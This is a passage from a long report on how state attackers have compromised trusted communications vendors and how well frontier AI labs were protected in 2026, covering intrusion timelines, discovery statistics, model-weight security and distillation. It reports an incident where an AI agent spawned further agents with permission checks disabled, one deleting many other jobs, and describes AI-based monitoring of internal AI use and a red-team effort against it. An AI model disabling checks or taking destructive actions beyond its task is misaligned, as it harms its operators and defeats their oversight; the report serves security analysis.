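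Some victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam and ignored them. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password might be a fraud, so he changed it without using the link. A month later, the FBI told him that hackers had read his personal mail.

### What Microsoft still did not know

Microsoft drew up 46 possible explanations for the theft of the key, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break its encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. By November it had told the board that it could find no such file containing the key. It did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. When the board finished its review that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained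 the key.

The stolen key may have come from an earlier break-in. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, which made mobile network technology. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an engineer's laptop there. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer access to its corporate network, and the group used this access between April and August 2021 to look for information about login systems. Microsoft suspects that this is connected to the stolen key but has no direct evidence.

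The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large cloud providers already had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft also had reason to expect such an attack, because Storm-0558 had been pursuing login systems for more than a decade. Google linked it to the group behind a 2009 campaign that hit Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, which made login devices for tens of millions of people.

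Because Microsoft does not know how the thieves got the key, it cannot be sure that it has closed the route they used. The board also considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys. Months later, in January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that another group of hackers had read its corporate email, and it later said that they had also reached some of its source code. The US government attributes that break-in to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which it also blames for SolarWinds.

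### Salt Typhoon and the telecom operators

Storm-0558 used one stolen key to enter mailboxes at many organisations. Salt Typhoon, another hacking group that the US government links to China, broke into one phone or internet company after another over several years. China denies involvement.

A 1994 US law requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers had broken into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, and might have reached the systems that handled these orders. The following month, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen records of customers' calls and accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government or politics. They said the hackers had also copied some of the information covered by court-ordered requests from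 US law enforcement.

Such information might show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI was watching. The two agencies did not say whether the hackers had used the wiretap systems to listen to calls, as the intruders in Athens had done with Vodafone's. The US case therefore shows that intruders obtained sensitive material about surveillance, but not that they took control of the surveillance.

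The official count of victims grew over time. By the end of December 2024 the White House had identified nine US telecom companies as victims. On 27 August 2025 agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory that traced the activity back to at least 2021 and connected it to three Chinese technology companies. The FBI said at the same time that the campaign had started in 2019, affected at least 200 US organisations and reached 80 countries. The larger totals also include victims other than telecom companies, since the advisory describes attacks on government, transport, hotel and military networks.

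The advisory said that the hackers had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws, and that investigators had not seen them use a zero-day. Many of the victims could therefore have blocked these attacks by installing available fixes. At one telecom company, according to the White House, a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers, the devices that direct traffic around a network.

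In December 2024 a CISA official said it was impossible to predict when the companies would fully evict the hackers. AT&T and Verizon announced later that month that they had secured their networks, and in mid-2025 a senior FBI official said the intruders were largely contained. These statements don't prove that the group lost all its access. The Cyber Safety Review Board had begun an investigation, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, before they had finished, so there is no public report on Salt Typhoon comparable to the one on Microsoft.

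In January 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 wiretap law required phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. It reversed the ruling that November, under new leadership.

### Why so much depended on so little access

Each of these companies had a practical reason to give a person or system wide access. A Twitter employee who handled complaints from any prominent user needed to be able to look up any account. A telecom company can repair its network faster if one administrator can reach every router. Microsoft stopped replacing its old keys because doing so had disrupted the service. Restricting such access makes ordinary work slower or less reliable, and helps only if someone tries to abuse the access.

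AI labs face the same pressures. An attacker who recruited an employee with emergency access to a lab's encryption keys, or stole that employee's login, might be able to bypass the defences that apply to everyone else. The communications cases show that a company with strong overall security can still depend on one old key or one administrator account, but they do not show how often AI labs allow such weaknesses.

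Access built for the police is harder to restrict, because the company cannot decide on its own to do without it. End-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys, prevents a phone company from reading messages for anyone, including the police. After the Salt Typhoon intrusions, CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets to use apps with this encryption, although the FBI had long complained that it obstructs lawful investigations. End-to-end encryption would have protected the content of the conversations intercepted in Athens and the United States. The phone numbers and email addresses that Twitter held, and the call records that Salt Typhoon stole, would still have been exposed, because the companies needed that information to run their services.

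## How long the compromises lasted and who found them

The compromises described so far stayed hidden for between a month and almost fifty years. The table measures each one from when the attacker gained access until the vendor, its customers or the public had proof. "At least" marks operations that the police themselves shut down, since nobody knows how much longer those would have stayed secret. The table leaves out XZ Utils because nobody has shown that a state was behind it, and Omnisec because it has no reliable start date.

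| Case | Start | First warning sign | First public suspicion or report | Proof and its source | Who ended it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email | May 2023 | June 2023: a customer's alert | July 2023 | June 2023: the customer's logs | Microsoft | 1 month |
| EncroChat | April 2020 | June 2020 | June 2020 | June 2020: the operators | The operators | 10 weeks |
| Vodafone Greece | August 2004 | January 2005: undelivered text messages | February 2006 | March 2005: the supplier, Ericsson | Vodafone | 7 months |
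| Twitter | December 2014 | Late 2015: a tip-off | October 2018 | December 2015: Twitter, after the tip-off | Twitter | 1 year |
| Sky ECC | June 2019 | None known | March 2021 | March 2021: police | Police | At least 1 year 9 months |
| SolarWinds | January 2019 | May 2020: odd traffic at a customer | December 2020 | December 2020: another customer, FireEye | FireEye and SolarWinds | 1 year 11 months |
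| Ghost | 2022 | None known | September 2024 | September 2024: police | Police | At least 2 years, roughly |
| ANOM | October 2018 | March 2021: a blog post | March 2021 | June 2021: the FBI | The FBI | At least 2 years 8 months |
| Juniper | August 2012 | 2012: a break-in taken for ordinary theft | December 2015 | December 2015: Juniper's code review | Juniper | 3 years 4 months |
| Salt Typhoon | 2019 | Unclear | October 2024 | November 2024: the FBI and CISA | Phone companies, perhaps not completely | About 5 years |
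| Crypto AG | June 1970 | By 1976: customers' complaints | 1982 | February 2020: leaked histories | The CIA, by selling the company | 49 years 8 months |
| Dual EC (alleged) | June 2006 | October 2004: a question about the constants | August 2007 | September 2013: leaked memos, not conclusive | NIST, after the leak | 7 years, if the allegation is true |

### When a compromise counts as discovered

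Crypto AG's place in the table depends heavily on what counts as discovery and where the count starts. After the agencies bought the company, it took about six years for customers to complain, 12 for a book to raise suspicions, 24 for the story to reach Swiss television and almost 50 for anyone to publish proof. Counting from Hagelin's handshake with Friedman in 1951 would add 19 years to each figure.

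Many customers stayed despite the warnings, partly because the company's denials were convincing. Michael Grupe, its chief executive in 1994, went on Swiss television to dispute charges he knew to be true. His performance "was credible, and may have saved the program", according to the CIA history quoted in the Daily Herald's reprint of Miller's article. More than a dozen countries were still using the company's products when the proof appeared in 2020.

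Suspicion of technology suppliers is also common. Miller compares the doubts about Crypto AG with those about the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. A government that dropped every supplier under suspicion would have few left, and in the 1990s Crypto AG looked like one more unproven case.

Start dates can be just as uncertain. SolarWinds' chief executive at first said the attack probably began on 4 September 2019, according to ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers first breached systems in September 2019*. He later moved the date back to January 2019. Customers were not exposed until the first tampered update came out in March 2020. Discovery therefore took 23 months counting from January 2019, 15 from September 2019, or nine from March 2020.

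The end date of the compromise is also unclear. *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack* (iTnews, 2021) reports that the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' own systems in June 2020. The company did not learn of the compromise until FireEye alerted it on 12 December, about six months later.

The one month listed for Microsoft covers only the time when the hackers are known to have read mailboxes. If Microsoft is right to suspect a connection with the 2021 break-in, they may have held the key for about two years, and the Microsoft case would move from the shortest in the table to the middle.

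Customers may not learn of a compromise when the vendor does. Vodafone had proof in March 2005, but the Greek public heard about the wiretaps only when the government held a press conference on 2 February 2006, according to Prevelakis and Spinellis. Twitter learned of its compromise in late 2015, but its users had to wait almost three years for a newspaper to report it.

### The median, calculated twice

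The median suits these figures better than the average, which Crypto AG alone pulls up to about six years. Without Dual EC, where sabotage is still an allegation, there are eleven cases. SolarWinds is the sixth longest, so the simple median is 23 months.

This calculation treats Sky ECC, Ghost and ANOM as if someone had discovered the compromises on the day police closed the services. Their times are only lower bounds on how long the compromises would have gone undiscovered, which statisticians call censored observations. Medical researchers usually handle patients who are still alive when a trial ends with the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each case for as long as it was under observation and then drops it without recording an event. Here, the event would be a discovery.

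Four of the eleven compromises were discovered within about a year, which leaves 7/11, or 64%, still hidden. Police closed Sky ECC at 21 months, so six cases remained when FireEye exposed SolarWinds at 23 months. That discovery lowers the share still hidden to 64% × 5/6, or 53%. Ghost and ANOM leave the count at roughly 24 and 32 months, so three cases remained when Juniper found its altered code at 40 months. The share then falls to 53% × 2/3, or 35%. This is the first time the estimate is below half, so the corrected median is 40 months.

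Adding Dual EC at seven years would barely change either figure, but removing any one of the three longest cases (Juniper, Salt Typhoon or Crypto AG) would bring the corrected median back down to 23 months. Even if the eleven cases were a random sample, a standard 93% confidence interval for the simple median would run from 7 to 40 months. The top of that range could be far higher, because three of the durations are lower bounds.

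The Kaplan–Meier method is also reliable only if the decision to close an operation had nothing to do with the risk of discovery. That may not be true of the police operations, since the FBI closed ANOM about three months after the blog post that raised doubts about it. The data are too limited to support a precise figure, but seven of the eleven compromises lasted more than 20 months, so long compromises were common.

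### Compromises that cannot appear in the table

The correction for censoring accounts for operations that ended before anyone found them. It can't account for operations that are still secret, because secret operations contribute no data.

A table of known operations can make them look too short-lived, because it leaves out those that are still secret. Suppose ten operations began in 2020, and five come to light within three years and five after twenty. A table drawn up in December 2026 would include only the first five, which would make such operations appear to last less than three years. The same bias affects most of the real table. Seven of its eleven cases began in October 2018 or later, so they could not have taken much more than eight years to discover, whereas the Crypto AG operation could have taken up to 56.

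If nobody had leaked the agencies' histories, Crypto AG would still be a case of strong suspicion, and the longest proven compromise in the table would have lasted about five years.

Police operations are probably overrepresented among the known cases, because prosecutors had to reveal them to use the messages. Intelligence agencies don't have to reveal theirs. RAND's experts were describing these undisclosed operations when they spoke of state attacks that had never become public.

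The table also omits some short compromises. A vendor that catches a state attacker in the first week may fix the problem and tell nobody, and reporters are less likely to cover a brief, failed operation than a long, successful one. These omissions would make the typical compromise in the table longer than the typical compromise overall. The hidden long operations probably matter more, but nobody can measure either group.

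### How ordinary intrusions compare

The best-known figures on ordinary break-ins come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates them for clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long intruders were inside a network before anyone detected them, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

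The median compromise lasted 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intrusions involving Brickstorm, a backdoor that some spies install on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average.

The simple median of 23 months for the trusted-vendor cases is about 50 times Mandiant's overall figure and nearly six times its espionage figure of 122 days. The corrected median of 40 months is about ten times the espionage figure. Nine of the eleven cases, all but EncroChat and Microsoft, lasted longer than 122 days.

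These ratios are only rough. Mandiant sells security services, and its data cover only the clients who hired it. The data also measure how long intruders stayed inside one organisation, whereas the five years for Salt Typhoon cover a campaign against many. Like the table, Mandiant's figures leave out intrusions that nobody noticed, since the victims had no reason to hire an investigator.

### Why state operations against vendors last longer

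Part of the difference comes from what the attackers want. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, has to reveal itself to collect the money. In 44% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, the attackers themselves told the victim about the breach. A spy reading messages gains more the longer nobody notices, and has no reason to break anything.

Spies also choose places that defenders cannot easily watch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes espionage groups that hide on routers and VPN devices, which usually cannot run the software that companies use to monitor their computers. A vendor's systems are an even better hiding place, because its customers cannot monitor them at all. The State Department, for example, could see who was opening its mail but had no way to detect the theft of a key from Microsoft.

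Long intrusions are also harder to investigate because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. An investigator who finds a year-old intrusion may be unable to tell how it began or what the attackers took. After the Microsoft intrusion, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers keep records of access to customers' data for at least six months. Six months of records would have covered the known period of that intrusion, but nine of the eleven cases in the table lasted longer.

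When a state owns or runs a vendor, it also controls how the vendor responds to complaints. Crypto AG, for example, could answer them with repairs that the NSA could still defeat. An outside intruder has no such control, which may help explain why Crypto AG and ANOM, the two companies that agencies secretly ran, are both in the half of the table with the longer compromises.

### What exposed them

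Most of the discoveries did not come from planned inspections. A malfunction led to the discovery at Vodafone, and Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, reports that customers had begun complaining about problems with text messages. FireEye discovered the SolarWinds compromise after questioning an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. Twitter received a tip-off, and someone who has never been publicly named gave reporters the Crypto AG histories.

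The State Department's mail log revealed the Microsoft intrusion. CISA and the FBI wrote in *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) that they knew of no other logs or events that would have detected it. Without that log, this compromise, the shortest in the table, might have lasted much longer.

Vendors discovered the compromise without outside help in only two of eight cases, Juniper and EncroChat, excluding the three services that police closed. Vodafone would be a third if its switch's automatic failure reports count, although Ericsson had to work out what they meant. A larger share of organisations in Mandiant's data, 52%, found the first evidence internally. Outsiders told another 34%, and the attackers told the remaining 14%.

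Juniper is the only case in which the proof came from an inspection. The company said it found the unauthorised code during an internal code review. It has never explained what prompted the review, and Checkoway and colleagues note that it failed or refused to give further details even after a congressional hearing. The review may have been routine, or Juniper may already have had a reason to look.

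Routine checks missed the compromise at Vodafone and did not cover the weakness that hackers used against Microsoft. Telecom technicians normally verify a switch's existing software before they install an upgrade, but at Vodafone the software appeared unaltered. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had also tampered with the verification command. In the Microsoft case, the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the US government's security requirements did not consistently include sound management of signing keys. A provider could pass an audit against those requirements and still have the same weakness.

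But inspections produced several of the early warnings. Customers and employees found flaws in Crypto AG's machines by testing them, Shumow and Ferguson found the problem with Dual EC by studying the published standard, and the blogger who doubted ANOM had examined one of its phones. Each was right that something was wrong, but none could prove who was responsible, and the vendor or standards body either gave an innocent explanation or carried on. Audits have therefore been better at raising suspicion of these compromises than at proving them.

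In the longest cases, much of the delay came after the first warning. Customers were complaining about Crypto AG's machines 44 years before the proof appeared. Juniper noticed a second break-in in 2014 but, according to Bloomberg, did not connect it to the 2012 break-in. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that Vodafone and Ericsson had all the information they needed to find the wiretaps long before any text message failed. The State Department, by contrast, contacted Microsoft the day after it noticed something wrong.

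## How well frontier labs were protected in 2026

The public evidence about lab security in 2026 is thinner than the evidence about Crypto AG or Microsoft. It consists mainly of a newspaper report about private reviews, the labs' own publications, and a few incidents in which outsiders or employees gained more access than they should have.

### How outsiders rated OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, a security level RAND designed to stop criminals and lone insiders, but not governments. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how both labs protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said this was well below what a lab needs against a state as capable as China.

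Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the labs' warnings about AI and their spending on cybersecurity. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes her as saying the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precision of the rating, because an outsider can study a lab's policies and interview its staff but cannot check whether a control works on a particular server or whether someone has left an old checkpoint unprotected. The rating could understate Anthropic's security if RAND missed defences that the company keeps secret, or overstate it if RAND missed weaknesses that the company has not found. Reuters could not independently verify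 the *Financial Times* report.

The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. It may draw on much the same evidence as the reviews, so the agreement adds only a little confidence.

The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters most for theft by employees. A lab that fully meets SL3 should be able to stop one engineer acting alone, but a lab just below it might not. Neither rating would give much reassurance about an engineer backed by a foreign intelligence service.

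Rosen said better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. She also wanted the US government to provide classified threat assessments and specialist help, which companies cannot buy.

The labs started with weak security. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team said that in 2022 the team had two people, both part-time. RAND assumes that an OC4 operation involves about 100 attackers.

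The labs have new secrets besides their weights. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption systems. According to Mehta, US officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. A mathematical discovery may fit in a short document, so it could leak through a staff message even if the weights stayed safe. RAND's 2024 security levels do not measure how well a lab protects such a document.

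### What Anthropic says it cannot stop

Anthropic disputed the reviews, but its risk report of August 2026 reaches a similar conclusion. According to Faisal, the company conceded in it that it did not yet protect Claude Opus 4 and more capable models well enough. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company designed its protections against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The company treats sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days as out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers.

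Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), its own standard, which is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. SL3 covers lone insiders, but ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall just short of SL3.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes Anthropic's reason for excluding state programmes that specifically target it. The company expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. This reasoning is harder to apply to newer models such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic held back from general release because tests showed a large improvement in its hacking ability, an ability a state's own hackers might well want.

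The essay also disputes the scope of the exclusion. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google run servers for Anthropic, and the essay argues that an attack from inside one of them would not need a state's backing or a zero-day. If so, Anthropic's standard should cover it. If Anthropic counts the cloud companies' staff as sophisticated insiders, its standard excludes attacks by many people it neither employs nor supervises.

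Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. Two people must approve access, so an attacker who deceives or recruits one employee still needs a second. People with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits how long an attacker can use a stolen session. Other controls allow only approved programs to run, require physical security keys and divide the network into separate parts.

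One control limits how fast data can leave, so the large size of the weights helps the defender. At 10 megabits per second, for example, copying out a terabyte would take more than nine days. Anthropic's actual limit may be higher or lower. At SL4, RAND would also expect a physical device to enforce the limit.

Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version and did not say which six. The company has a good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but outsiders cannot tell whether the caveats are minor.

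The report also describes how Anthropic monitors the AI systems its staff use. Other AI models check records of this use for signs of misbehaviour, covering all the output from some common coding agents but only 0.2% of certain other internal traffic. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

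In one incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use. The agent started more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because jobs were missing, much as failed text messages exposed the wiretaps at Vodafone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have prevented the incident, although monitoring still does not cover every employee on the sensitive clusters.

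### Anthropic's timetable

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in May 2026, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. By January 2027, it also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work, which AI models would search for signs of theft, sabotage or misbehaviour.

According to the same document, AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. On that schedule, a model that can do AI research might exist months before Anthropic finishes strengthening its systems. The company expects to have met most of its goals by then but warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

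In its roadmap, Anthropic also doubts that a network with no outside connections is feasible within one to two years. Such a network is one of the main ideas for reaching SL5, and the SL5 Task Force's draft relies on it. Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of its research into more ambitious security by mid-May 2026, but postponed it to the end of September so that staff could work on ordinary improvements. That may have been sensible, since a state attacker can also use ordinary weaknesses, as Salt Typhoon did.

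### What the other labs promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 companies' safety policies covered the security of model weights. Their security promises differ in which attackers they mention and how easily an outsider could check them. The table gives the 2025 versions of four policies, which the companies can revise.

| Company | Policy | What it says about protecting models |
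|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Recommends protection roughly equal to SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model's abilities |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Requires additional security controls for models that reach its "High" capability threshold |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Aims to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information |
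| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Restricts access to high-risk models, and for the most dangerous ones adds protection against theft as far as is feasible and commercially practicable |

Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to compare with the reviews because it uses RAND's levels. It recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of an AI research team at Google. The recommendation covers future models, so it does not show what protection the company has now. xAI, now part of SpaceX, promises protection only against attackers who do not work for a state. Meta's wording allows the company to decide that a defence would cost too much.

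None of these four commitments would require a company to resist an OC5 operation. They also largely let the company decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection.

### Outsiders inside OpenAI

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, gained access to OpenAI's internal source code in under 72 hours. They got in through a company that supplied OpenAI with an online forum, and they had help from Claude, the AI model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). The code repository they reached reportedly did not contain the model weights, and OpenAI fixed the flaws.

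*AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes the researchers' work as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to find and report flaws. OpenAI learned about a weakness that a hostile group might have kept secret.

The three-person Hacktron team worked for three days, or nine person-days. In RAND's scheme, an OC2 attacker is one capable person working for several weeks, so the team used no more time than an attacker that SL2 is supposed to stop. This does not put OpenAI below SL2, because RAND's levels apply to weights and the researchers did not reach any. They may also have been more skilled than a typical OC2 attacker. RAND wrote its budgets in 2024, and AI models can now do some of the work that once took a larger team.

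A spy would still value the code because it can contain training methods that a rival could use in its own models. At Juniper, investigators treated the theft of source code as an ordinary loss of trade secrets, and the hackers later returned and altered the product. Hacktron's test showed that a minor supplier could provide a way into OpenAI's internal systems, though it did not show that anyone could alter the company's models.

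In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the company's technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because executives thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

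### The Google engineer who copied AI secrets

Google had been strengthening its defences since a Chinese hacking campaign hit it in 2009, but it was slow to notice an employee copying its AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined in 2019, began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He first copied the files' contents into new documents, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

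Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, which described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and networking equipment for its AI supercomputers. Such files could help another company build computers to train its own models. The trade secrets in the indictment did not include model weights.

While working at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China and sought investors for it. In December 2023 Google noticed he had uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the files and kept no other copies. Later that month Google learned he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as his company's chief executive. It then searched its records and found the earlier uploads. Security cameras had also recorded a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a US office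 so that he appeared to be at work.

Google discovered the uploads about 19 months after they began. Like Twitter, it already had records that could have revealed the problem but did not examine them until something else made it suspicious. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that Google had not treated the documents as secrets, because thousands of employees could open them.

A federal jury in San Francisco rejected this defence in January 2026 and convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but not that a Chinese agency had recruited him. The case is strong evidence of what one insider could take from Google, but it is weaker evidence of a state operation than the Twitter case, in which an adviser to a Saudi prince paid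 an employee.

### Using Mythos without holding its weights

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people were using its models without permission. The company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The contractors worked for data-labelling companies, which employ people to write and rate training examples. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable.

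The access stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. The company said the contractors had not reached any weights or customer data.

Anthropic ended the contractors' access to Mythos Preview by blocking the key, but that would not have stopped someone who held the weights.

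The difference matters particularly for Anthropic's newest models. Fable 5, which the company sells widely, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, but filters block more dangerous requests to Fable. A thief who copied Fable's weights would have Mythos 5 without the filters that customers face on Anthropic's servers.

The August report also disclosed a longer failure involving these suppliers. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human-feedback contractors without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught. About 50,000 people had access during this period, and they exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

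Nobody stole a model in this incident, but it shows that Anthropic had overlooked a large group of outside workers. The company acknowledged that its previous risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A supplier's employees can be a weak point even when a lab vets its own staff carefully.

Semafor has also reported that a group linked to China gained unauthorised access to Mythos. Such access would be more worrying than the contractors' because a state might benefit from it, but a group that can only send requests to a model does not have its weights. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, found hackers misusing the company's less capable models but no malicious activity on Mythos or Fable. This does not rule out access through an account that appeared legitimate, because a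 company can look for misuse only in activity it can see.

### Copying abilities through distillation

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. During distillation, the original weights never leave the developer's servers, and the new model usually gains only some of the original's abilities.

Anthropic had already accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, the companies wanted Claude's abilities in areas such as coding and using software tools. The counts and the identification of the companies come from Anthropic's own investigation.

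Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it obtains at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and leads to a real improvement on tests of high-risk abilities such as coding, hacking and biology. Anthropic attributes about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, the fewest of the three companies. A transcript can contain several exchanges, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but all three companies probably passed the threshold for volume. It is harder to establish how much their models improved as a result.

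Anthropic tries to make its outputs less useful for training. It shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original. A smaller model also rewrites many of the comments that Fable 5 makes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested these defences by training models on the altered text. The models gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking than from the original text, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

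Anthropic expects that as it checks customers more carefully and protects its outputs against distillation, attackers who want unrestricted use of a model will have a stronger reason to steal the weights. It also expects there to be more places where attackers might break in as it rents computers from more providers, some with weaker security than others.

### What is known about stolen weights

No lab or government has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The incidents at OpenAI and Google involved source code, internal messages and technical documents. The contractors at Anthropic used a model but did not copy it. The companies accused of distillation collected answers from models.

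In both leaks that RAND cited, the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders, so the leaker did not have to break into its systems. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone posted them online. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

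Both leaks also became known because someone published the files. A state that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep them private. The developer would still have its own copy, so it would have to find the theft in its records of who had opened the weights and what data had left its network.

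## Where a frontier lab differs from a communications vendor

The communications cases show that capable states can get into trusted companies and often stay for years. They are an imperfect guide to frontier labs, partly because a state may want different things from a lab and the lab's own government may not need to break in. Some differences make secret access harder than it was at Crypto AG, a cipher company the CIA secretly owned, while others make it easier or unnecessary.

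### One theft or lasting access

Someone who wants a model's weights needs to copy them only once, but an agency that reads messages has to keep its access so that it can read new ones. Every extra month gives a technician or a customer another chance to notice the intrusion. Someone stealing weights would therefore not need to stay hidden for nearly as long as the intruders at Vodafone or SolarWinds did.

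Stealing model weights requires moving far more data than stealing messages, which gives the lab something to watch for. The 60,000 emails that hackers took from the State Department would probably fit on a memory stick, and similar messages move through a network all day.

Stolen weights also go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms have made each unit of computing power about three times as effective each year. Together, these increase what researchers call effective compute about 15-fold a year. If that rate continued, the newest model would have about 15 times the effective compute of a frontier model stolen a year earlier, and about 225 times that of one stolen two years earlier.

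A stolen model that is good at finding software flaws would still find them a year later, so a state that wants one particular ability may need only one theft. To keep up with the frontier, a state would have to steal each new model or keep its access to the lab, and its risk of discovery would then be much the same as that of an agency reading messages.

### A company that knows it is a target

Frontier labs employ security teams and say publicly that states want their models, but this helps less than it might seem to. Microsoft also had a large security staff, and knew that the group that stole its signing key had been attacking login systems for years.

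The more important difference from Crypto AG is that a lab's managers presumably want to keep spies out, so an engineer who finds a strange program on a server can expect colleagues to investigate.

A state would also struggle to buy a frontier lab in secret. The leading labs are worth far more than Crypto AG was, and their largest investors are well known. A state could more plausibly recruit a manager or hold a hidden minority stake, but neither would let it dictate how the lab responds to every warning.

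### Know-how is harder to guard than a file

A state might get more lasting value from a lab's algorithmic insights, its techniques and know-how, than from its models. Some insights concern the main training run, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model afterwards or reduce the cost of running it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further.

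RAND expects labs at SL2 and above to keep weights on servers and off laptops. Labs can't confine know-how this way, because it is spread across code, design documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Even the most valuable ideas can leak easily. Participants in RAND's workshop said the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer architecture behind most large language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

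The list of 44 attack vectors reflects this. RAND's 2024 list for weights had three vectors under "nontrivial access to data or networks", the category that includes wiretaps, while the list for insights has nine. The number of human intelligence vectors rises from five to seven. The six vectors specific to insights include approaching former employees, drawing information out of someone in conversation and reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder.

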